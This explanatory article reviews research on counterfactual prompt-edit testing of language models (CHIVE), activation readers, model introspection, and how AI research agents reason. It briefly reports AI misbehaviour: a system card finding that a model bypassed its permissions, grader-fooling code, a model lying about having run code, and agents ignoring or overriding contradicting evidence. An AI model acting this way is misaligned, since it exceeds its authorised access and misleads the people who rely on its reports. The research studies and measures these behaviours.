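*Would this change your answer?*, published by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in August 2026, describes a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that does this automatically. CHIVE starts from an odd behaviour and looks for its cause, whereas researchers in the hint experiments plant a cause and look for its effect.

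### Investigating an odd answer

CHIVE starts with a large set of prompts, mostly from a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat, and samples 30 responses to each from the model under study. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script included a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it gives 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

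An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question to identify the behaviour. Here the question was roughly "Does the response treat max as the top of the range?" Another model answers this question for every response, and the wording stays the same throughout the investigation so that the rates are comparable.

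The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how much the rate has changed. For randomNum, the results included these:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
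| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

Renaming max and min to a and b cut the number of responses with errors from 26 to 1, a fall of 83 percentage points. Gemma still made errors more than half the time when the names were upper and lower, which also suggest the limits of a range. The rest of the script made little difference.

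Finally, a judge model reviews the experiments and gives a score from 1 to 10 for how well they support the investigator's explanation. For their evaluation data, the researchers average five of these scores and keep investigations with an average of at least 8. Each investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude fees.

The measured rates are facts about Gemma's behaviour and would be just as valid if a weaker investigator had chosen the edits. The written explanations are less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues think many are partly wrong or leave out important causes, so they don't treat the explanations as ground truth.

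The report on randomNum shows why this is sensible. It lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma was avoiding any mention of a bug to stay helpful. Yet asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate. The request may just have made Gemma read the code more carefully, so the result doesn't prove the idea, but "refuted" is too strong.

### From experiments to test questions

The researchers build a test from these experiments by writing claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between, such as the 44-point change from asking about bugs.

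The wide gap allows for random variation. If a behaviour's true rate were 50% under both prompts, two batches of 30 responses would still differ by 13 points or more over a third of the time, but almost never by 50. However, a behaviour that occurs only 30% of the time can't fall by 50 points, so the claim that an edit reduces it doesn't count as true even if the edit eliminates it.

The false claims aren't easy to spot, because each is a hypothesis that the investigator considered worth testing. The model that describes each edit has no access to the result, so its description can't reveal the answer.

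Three filters remove claims that would make poor questions. The first removes behaviours without a concrete cause. For example, nobody could be expected to predict that a trivial rewording would change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. The second has an agent make each edit again from its description, and drops the claim if the result doesn't recur. The third drops claims based on edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering and balancing true and false claims. The filtering favours behaviours with tidy causes, but the main results were the same on the full set.

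CHIVE can also find omissions in written reasoning without planting a hint. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and explained in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times. Researchers who use a model to shortlist compounds could shuffle the list to check whether order affects the choice.

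### Testing the activation readers

The researchers then tested whether activation readers help predict the results of these experiments. They gave a predictor agent the conversation and a claim, and it estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors worked from the conversation alone, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

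All three kinds of reader had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had implanted in models. Here none of them helped. These are the AUROC scores for claims about Gemma:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
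| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Most of the differences are tiny, but Gemini did much worse with either kind of autoencoder.

The researchers tried to overturn this result by repeating the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and by varying the number of calls to the readers and how much of the conversation each call covered. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each reader's prompts and settings. None of these changes made the readers useful on this test.

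### Why the readers didn't help

The predictors did use the readers' outputs. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was representing MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor lowered the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25. This was right, since the edit didn't change Gemma's recommendation.

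In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called xqc, which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and when the investigator changed that setting, the behaviour stopped. The channel belongs to a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had recalled a famous name, so it lowered its probability that the edit mattered from 0.56 to 0.32, making a correct prediction wrong.

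In both cases, as in most others, the autoencoder made the predictor more likely to judge that the edit wouldn't matter. With the autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The outputs usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never a causal connection between them. Only 3 of 479 true claims about Gemma (0.6%) came with an autoencoder description stating that the feature caused the behaviour. Checking every token in the conversations, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

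Weaker clues were more common. A judge found at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the clues contained some information. But adding them to predictions made from the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that nearly all of that information was already in the conversation.

So the readers gave the predictor evidence of correlation when it needed evidence of cause. Gemma's activations may well represent famous streamers when it writes "xqc", whether it copied the name from a default setting or recalled it from training. Finding out which happened would take an experiment, or perhaps a tool that examines the model's weights and circuits. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether activations lack the causal information or current readers fail to report it. They suggest training readers on CHIVE's data.

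Activations can contain information about what a model is about to do. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a test with multiple-choice questions about a response that Qwen3.6-27B had not yet written. An activation oracle already trained to predict behaviour answered 71% correctly, compared with 48% for a different model that read only the prompt. But this test requires predicting what a model will do with its current prompt, while CHIVE requires predicting what it would do with another prompt, whose activations the reader never receives.

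This also helps explain why implanted behaviours are easier to detect. When researchers train a model to keep a word secret, the word shows up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. An investigator can find it by looking for concepts that don't belong. With natural behaviours, the cause is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. For example, we would expect to find "max" and "min" in the activations of a model that is reading about max and min.

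People who work on these readers often defend them as a way to generate hypotheses, which other methods can then test. *Would this change your answer?* looks at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, Claude reported its own answer of 491 although its tool had returned 492. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models that had finished training before the cases were published. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses at least 6 times out of 10. For the 491 case, both models' first guess was the correct cause every time.

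The people who wrote those descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, if a reader's main use is to suggest hypotheses about a particular behaviour, asking a good model for its top ten guesses would be much cheaper.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations, followed by a claim from CHIVE, and trained them to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model had investigated itself, but Opus had investigated the smaller one, so any improvement in the smaller model might have come from Opus's choice of experiments.

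After training, both models were much better at predicting how edits to the prompt would change their behaviour, including in conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that was not used in training. They scored within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without any special training. A researcher with access to a strong model could therefore have got predictions about as good by asking it.

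The training also carried over to hints, which were not in the training data. Each model received a conversation in which it had agreed with a hint, then predicted whether it would have answered differently without the hint. When the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dilemma, Qwen3-8B always predicted a different answer before training. After training, it predicted a different answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, and in 9% of the cases where it hadn't.

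The larger model still said yes too rarely, and recognised only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer. This is still better transfer than Hase and Potts found when they trained models on hints and tested them on related questions. Models seem to learn something more general from training on thousands of different behaviours than from training on one.

A model that could name a cause nobody had thought of would be more useful than one that predicts the result of a proposed edit, since anyone can run the edit. The researchers therefore also trained models to write open-ended explanations, with supporting experiments, but the results were weaker. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model's accuracy at recognising whether a hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve.

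The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the results of CHIVE's experiments. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Those from the trained models helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The lack of benefit before training contrasts with the gains that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found. Most of their cases were short lists of features, where an explanation can name the few that matter. CHIVE's cases are mistakes and strange choices in long conversations. An explanation of why an agent chose an odd analysis halfway through a project is closer to CHIVE's cases, so it deserves less trust than an explanation of why a tool, given a short table of properties, rejected a compound.

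### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have privileged access, or it may have learned about its habits from the training examples, as any other model could.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the usual way to tell these apart. They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. If the first model predicts its own behaviour in new cases better than the second model does, it probably has information that wasn't in the examples. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defends a similar standard, under which a model must do better than another model that has seen the same prompt and output.

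Researchers used CHIVE's data to train Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on about 24,000 claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

Other studies have found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of a model's output, such as its second character. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, so differences in ability can't explain both results. More training didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

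In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints suggesting an answer to multiple-choice questions. They then trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen got both parts right for its own answers 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model of the same size. The same pairing showed no such advantage on CHIVE's claims.

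*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) instead examined cases where a model's behaviour no longer matched the explanations it was trained on. These cases arise because training a model to explain itself slightly changes its behaviour, so the training explanations gradually go out of date. In these cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour about 80% of the time on two kinds of question about undue influence, and 63% of the time on questions about refusing requests, even though nobody had shown it examples of the new behaviour.

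This worked only when an extra term in the training kept the model's behaviour close to the original. In models trained that way, replacing activations to change an answer also tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the extra term. So the model seems to have explained its answers using some of the same internal processing that produced them, which another model couldn't do.

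The largest advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, which used CHIVE for part of its training data. The paper trained Qwen3.6-27B, in a separate role called the observer, to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied or given in to a user's opinion. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same examples.

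That gap probably overstates the benefit of privileged access. One test asked whether Qwen had lied, for instance by claiming to have run code when it hadn't. GLM-5.3, an ordinary outside model, scored 0.995 on it by reading the conversation. Neither of the two larger models scored above 0.63 in their detailed results. GLM-5.3 had no inside information, so a lack of it can't explain their low scores. The training may not have worked well on them. The gap is much smaller when the comparison is with GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.828 over all the tests.

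Binder and colleagues also found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour when the question was whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models on several kinds of question about their own behaviour and found no consistent advantage. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, although one pair of models did show an advantage.

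Models are not naturally good at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change their answers. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a simple maths problem. Adding a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini's in all 10. When asked whether the statement would change their answers, both models answered no.

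Models may have an advantage when the behaviour is short enough to simulate internally, which would reconcile these findings. Binder and colleagues think their models may have predicted their own behaviour this way. Simulation is feasible for the next word or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but much harder for a long response, and their models failed to predict things like the sentiment of a film review they would write. CHIVE's claims mostly concern long responses and how often something would happen after an edit, which is harder still to predict.

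This doesn't explain everything, because Binder and colleagues also found no advantage in predicting whether hints would sway a model, while Li and colleagues found a large one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may need to learn its general habits before it can use inside information, which would take more data when the questions are more varied.

The evidence that models have some privileged access on short, narrow tasks is fairly good. There is much less reason to think this access helps a model explain an odd decision in a long piece of work, so a scientist investigating such a decision would lose little by asking a different model.

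### Claims in system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic often uses activation readers in its system cards, and most of the researchers behind CHIVE work there. In a post accompanying *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers discuss what their results mean for this use of activation readers.

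The CHIVE paper points out several differences between its test and Anthropic's use of the readers. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer representations inside the model. System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, rather than what would have happened if something had been different.

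But these kinds of claim are hard to separate. One system card reported that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The researchers note that this is reassuring only if it means the model wouldn't have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and the readers gave no extra help with causal claims on CHIVE's test. Until that changes, the researchers think people should treat causal claims based on these tools "only... as suggestive evidence".

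They would also like system cards to distinguish what a reader revealed from what was already visible in the transcript. Most case studies don't compare the reader with someone who saw only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the reader added.

The test has limits. Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. This excludes methods such as steering. The best possible score is also unknown, since some results may be unpredictable without running the edit. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can sample from the model can answer all of CHIVE's questions by running the edits. They consider this hard to avoid, because a test needs known answers, but people most need activation readers when there is no other way to check. Still, failing on easy cases suggests that a method would also do poorly on hard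 ones.

Scientists can edit prompts to check a research tool's decisions. If a tool rejects a compound, a chemist can run the original prompt 30 times and a version with a safe toxicity figure 30 times. If rejections fall from 26 to 1, the figure made a large difference. She can also change things that shouldn't matter, such as the compound's place in a list or the name of a column. If the rejections stop when she moves the compound, she has found a flaw in how the tool decides, whatever reasons it gave. If nothing changes, she has ruled out only the flaws she tested for.

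Changing the prompt is practical when the tool answers in a few seconds. But an agent may take hundreds of steps to reach a conclusion, and an early edit may lead it to run different analyses, which makes the runs hard to compare. The user may not be able to do 60 complete runs, and will often have the record of only one.

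## Classifying the reasoning steps of research agents

DENDRAL, an early AI program, worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, which measures the masses of the molecule's fragments. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed it in 1965. The program generated candidate structures and eliminated those that didn't fit the spectrum. Because it followed explicit rules throughout, the record of a single run was enough to check its reasoning. A chemist who doubted the answer could look up why the program had eliminated an alternative.

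The record of a research agent's run contains what the model wrote and what its tools returned, but not the rules that led from one step to the next. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used the text to try to reconstruct the connections between steps. They concluded that the process these agents follow cannot justify the knowledge they produce.

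### Eight domains and six agents

The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four domains mostly require the agent to carry out a procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict a material's properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent has to form and test hypotheses about something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution, or the layout of an electrical circuit.

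Each agent combined one of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B) with one of two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool calls in a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, it makes the calls in a fixed format that the software reads directly.

Claude did best overall and built the catalyst surfaces correctly in every trial. Using ReAct, it identified the ions in 60% of trials when there were three to five common candidates, but in 28% when there were 15 or more. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were 6% and 0%.

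### Turning a run into a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the annotation. It labelled each step of a run as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement (an interpretation of the evidence) or a commitment (settling on an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support). It then linked steps that depended on each other. The paper lists updates as a kind of step, but in the annotation an update is a link from an old hypothesis to a revised one.

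Suppose an agent has to identify the one metal ion in a clear solution, and its run begins like this:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| The agent writes that the ion may be silver | Hypothesis |
| It adds hydrochloric acid | Test |
| A white solid forms | Evidence |
| It writes that this fits silver | Judgement |
| It adds ammonia to the solid | Test |
| The solid doesn't dissolve | Evidence |

Silver chloride dissolves in ammonia, so the last result counts against silver. There are several ways the run could continue:

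- The agent writes that the ion can't be silver and is probably lead. The graph gains a link from the silver hypothesis to the lead hypothesis, and the run counts as one with a belief revised after refutation.
- The agent doesn't mention the ammonia result and answers "silver". No link leads from that result to anything else, so the run counts as one with ignored evidence.
- The agent writes that silver chloride should have dissolved, then answers "silver" anyway. The researchers call this a contradiction without repair.

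If the agent switches to lead and answers immediately, lead is an untested claim. If it first warms the solid, which dissolves, and then adds potassium iodide, which produces a yellow solid, two separate tests support lead. The researchers call this convergent evidence. Each pattern has a particular shape in the graph, so software can count them.

### What the rates mean

These are the main results:

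| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No belief ever updated | 71% |
| Evidence ignored | 68% |
| Hypothesis formed from evidence | 65% |
| Untested claim | 53% |
| Belief revised after refutation | 26% |
| Convergent evidence from several tests | 7% |

The classifications of reasoning steps come from 619 annotated runs of the 25,000, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

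Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs in the procedural domains, 66% in synthesis planning and 60% in the domains that required hypotheses. Untested claims were more common than average in the hypothesis domains, at 63%, and convergent evidence was at or below 10% everywhere. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason the same way whatever the task demands.

But the figures for ignored evidence are strange if they measure bad reasoning. They are highest in the procedural domains, where agents were generally most successful. Claude, the most successful model, also had the highest figure, at 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

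One likely reason is that a run counts if the agent ignores evidence even once. Suppose a run contains 20 tool results and the agent has a 5.5% chance of ignoring each one. The chance that it ignores at least one is

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68.

So an agent could use nearly 95% of its evidence and still produce the headline figure. Claude also tended to make more tool calls than the other models, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused.

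Another reason is that the rules for drawing links don't allow a link from evidence to a test. If an agent lists the files in a folder and then opens the right one, it has obviously used the list, but the graph will show the list as ignored unless the agent also writes down an interpretation. The instructions also told Claude to omit a link when it was uncertain. Ignored evidence, untested claims and unrevised beliefs are all identified by missing links, so this instruction makes the agents look worse on all three.

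Agents revised their output after refutation in 26% of all runs, including runs where nothing contradicted them, for example because their first guess was right. Science News reports that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time, which is easy to misread as a share of just the runs where such evidence appeared.

According to a table in the paper's appendix, Claude revised a belief after refutation in 41% of runs and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23%. Even if no run contained both, Claude revised a belief in 41 of every 64 runs with one or the other, or about two-thirds. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 21 of 45, or just under half. These rates are too low for a scientist, but both models did revise their beliefs in a substantial share of such runs.

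The text of the same appendix gives very different numbers, with revision in only 4% of Claude's runs and 1% of GPT-4o's, perhaps because it describes an earlier round of annotation. The text also says that reasoning breakdowns are consistently more common than productive patterns for all the models. In the table, this is true only of GPT-OSS-120B. The average productive pattern appears in 36% of Claude's runs and the average breakdown in 30%, and the figures for GPT-4o are almost the same.

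Some individual runs still show serious reasoning failures. In one, Claude proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. Its simulation predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then dismissed the discrepancy as a simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

The paper's main example of ignored evidence is less clear. Claude retrieved a list of 20 possible structures, including the correct one, and according to the annotation never used it. But in the excerpt, Claude mentions the list twice and decides to focus on the methyl esters in it. It then simulates a compound with 16 carbon atoms, when the formula required 18. Claude used the list badly, and the graph can't distinguish this from ignoring it.

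### How people checked the annotation

Two experts refined the annotation instructions on 50 runs until they were satisfied with the results. Three experts then reviewed the annotations of 25 runs. They agreed with Claude's labels and links 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time.

High agreement is less impressive when nearly every label gets the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers each approve 96% of the labels and reject the rest at random. They will agree on 0.96² + 0.04², or about 92%, without having noticed any of the same mistakes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

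*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.067.

Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted version of kappa, which gives 0.853. It assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, so it equals 2*p*ₒ − 1, which is the 92.6% agreement on a different scale. They are right that ordinary kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every label is correct. But the check shows only that experts accepted most of what Claude had marked, not that they could agree on its errors.

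The reviewers also seem to have judged only the links Claude drew, which wouldn't reveal how many it had missed. It would be better to have people draw the graphs themselves from the unannotated runs.

The researchers had experts label 773 runs by hand, using a different set of labels and one expert per run. In Claude's ReAct runs, the experts marked 319 steps as wrong reasoning and 255 as loops, where the agent repeats tool calls without using what it has learned. They also marked 413 attempts to validate a result. These labels are good evidence that the agents often reasoned badly, but they don't confirm the rates in the graphs.

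Neither method can detect reasoning that the agent didn't write down. If an agent considered the ammonia result and had a good reason to discount it, but left this out of its written reasoning, the graph would show the result as ignored. Since written reasoning isn't always faithful, an agent might describe a revision that had no effect on its answer. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, point out that tool calls don't show why the agent made them either. They want agents to record which decision is pending, what evidence they had before and after each action, and how they expected the evidence to change.

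Ríos-García and colleagues say that agents don't adapt their reasoning as a human practitioner would, but they annotated no human runs for comparison, so it is also hard to know what a good score would be. Chemists surely record some results that they never mention again, possibly in more than 68% of experiments.

Some evidence suggests that people and models differ at another step, when proposing hypotheses. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect, while human scientists did so more freely. This finding doesn't cover how people or models treat the evidence afterwards.

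### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

If agents reason badly, developers could try to improve either the model or the scaffold. To compare the two, the researchers first gave each model multiple-choice questions on the knowledge and reasoning needed in each domain. They estimated each model's ability *θ* from

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ*−*b*)),

where *b* is the difficulty of a question and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With *a* = 1 and an ability 2 points above the difficulty, the chance is 88%.

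The researchers then used these abilities, along with the domain, the difficulty level, the scaffold and the detail of the tool descriptions, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that progress will require changes to the models rather than more work on scaffolds.

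These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. The three models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. A study with three similar models and two very different scaffolds could easily produce the opposite result. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more advanced scaffolds, such as those with separate planning stages or several cooperating agents.

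Even the choice between the two scaffolds mattered a great deal for one model, GPT-OSS-120B. It never built a catalyst surface correctly with ReAct but always did with structured tool calling, and its score on predicting material properties rose from 0% to 80%. It often made formatting errors, such as leaving out a closing tag in ReAct. The statistical model gives each scaffold one effect shared by all three language models, so averaging mostly hides a large effect on only one of them.

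The researchers also say the reasoning patterns persist across scaffolds, but the graphs can't show this because they cover only ReAct runs. In the runs experts labelled by hand, Claude made 240 planning statements with ReAct and 34 with structured tool calling.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, borrowed this classification of steps to test a more ambitious scaffold. Their agents investigated which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. The scaffold requires agents to register each hypothesis with a probability, which they can change only by attaching evidence. They can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In one run, the agent gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 as evidence came in and rejected it.

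With an ordinary planning scaffold, GPT-5.5 spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. With the new scaffold, it followed evidence with a belief update 78% of the time. There were only three runs with each scaffold, and the difference is partly due to how belief updates are counted. The software counts one whenever the agent attaches evidence and changes the probability, and agents with the planning scaffold had no tool for doing this.

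The experiment shows that a scaffold can make an agent write down its beliefs, but not that the agent reasons better. The agent also chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi admit that the agent may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. But a chemist could look up which evidence led the agent to reject an alternative, much as she could with DENDRAL.

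### Starting from someone else's good work

Ríos-García and colleagues also replayed part of an earlier run, either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two, and let a new agent continue from there. They did this with both successful and failed runs.

One or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate when the task was to predict material properties, but only a nearly complete run helped with identifying ions or molecules and planning syntheses. This may be because the early steps of good and bad runs look much the same. Almost any attempt to identify an ion begins by adding a reagent and noting the colour, so having those steps done already helps little.

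When agents were given nearly complete failed runs, their success rates at identifying ions and molecules were 12% or less. The researchers take this as a sign that faulty reasoning strongly anchors an agent, which is plausible. The low success rate for ions may also be because the failed run used up most of the agent's limited supply of solution.

According to the paper's abstract, the poor reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. But the paper reports the results of this experiment as success rates, not as graphs of how the agents reasoned.

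The researchers also measured how often an agent succeeds in every one of *k* attempts at the same task. For an agent with a 50% chance of success each time, the chance of four successes in a row is

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06,

and for five it is 0.03. At 90% per attempt, the chance of four in a row is still 0.66. For identifying ions and molecules, the measured figure fell below 0.05 within four to six attempts.

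A steep fall was almost inevitable, because the researchers had picked tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. Even at 80%, an agent has only an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The fall doesn't explain why the agents failed, but it means that one success is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. If a chemist can afford to run her agent four times and gets three different answers, she has reason to doubt them even before reading the records.

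### Newer models and altered data

None of the three models in this study is among the strongest today. Newer evidence on whether agents ignore data comes from an experiment that doesn't rely on labelling steps. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells to agents built on five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. They then altered the data files, either removing the evidence for the right answer or reversing it so that it supported another option.

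In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, using data with that gene deleted. The agent noticed that the gene, PECAM1, was missing, but still gave it as the answer because it was "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer as correct.

The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li calculated a stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the agent reacts when the evidence is removed and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The Claude agents scored 41% on this measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest despite being the least accurate, and the most accurate agents scored lowest.

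Most agents that kept the old answer never mentioned that the data contradicted well-known biology, though a scientist might reasonably distrust data for that reason. Replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. So the agents could usually analyse the data, but they often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead.

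This is better evidence that agents ignore data than the graphs are, because it shows what happens to the answer when the data change. But it comes from only 18 questions, and the multiple-choice format allows agents to answer by elimination. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, agents chose the original answer less than half as often once the evidence was removed.

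Zhang and Li also give a general argument against judging an agent from one record. For any record, one can imagine two agents that would both have produced it, only one of which would have changed its answer if the data had been different. Anyone who sees only the record has to give both agents the same verdict, however carefully they classify the steps. The argument doesn't apply to DENDRAL because chemists had its rules as well as its record, so they could work out what it would have done with a different spectrum.

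Other recent evidence on whether agents change their minds is more encouraging. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared studies and reviewed each other's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. It is hard to turn this into a rate without knowing how many of the other 42 had something to correct, but it shows that some agents revise their claims when they work among others who check them.

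### Whether the process can justify the result

Kevin Jablonka, who co-wrote the April study, told Science News that in science you typically can't trust a result unless you also trust the process behind it. The study concludes that the process these agents follow can't justify what they produce.

That seems too strong a claim to make about all of them. Many philosophers think a belief can be justified by coming from a reliable process, whether or not anyone can follow the steps. Claude's catalyst surfaces do quite well by that standard, since it got every one right, but its answers with 15 or more candidate ions do badly because most were wrong.

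Ríos-García and colleagues would reply that nobody knows how reliable a careless process will be on new problems. This is a fair objection, since Claude's perfect record covers only three surface-building tasks. *Position*, an ICML paper subtitled *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known method for identifying particles. In 8 of them, incorrect reasoning led the agent to a result that looked right, but the reasoning failed when conditions changed.

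The rates also aren't enough to show that a particular run was unsound, because that depends on whether the evidence the agent neglected bears on its conclusion. An agent that ignored a list of files may still have tested its conclusion thoroughly, and an agent with a flawless graph may have decided on its answer from memory.

A chemist can often use her knowledge of the subject to judge that from the record of one run, without needing 60. She can pick out the tool results that would be surprising if the answer were right and see what the agent did about each one. In the isopropyl ester run, this would have led her straight to the three missing hydrogen atoms.

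## Finding methodological faults in AI-written papers

A chemist with the record of her agent's run can look for results the agent neglected, but someone reading a published paper sees only what the author included. Some research agents now write the paper as well. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out machine-learning projects from the first plan to the finished manuscript.

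Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. A program learns from the training set, the researchers use the validation set to choose between versions, and they use the test set once, for the final score. Luo and colleagues looked for four faults:

- **Poor benchmark choice:** testing a method on datasets that are easy or unrepresentative.
- **Data leakage:** letting a program learn from the examples that will later test it.
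- **Metric misuse:** reporting whichever measure of success looks best.
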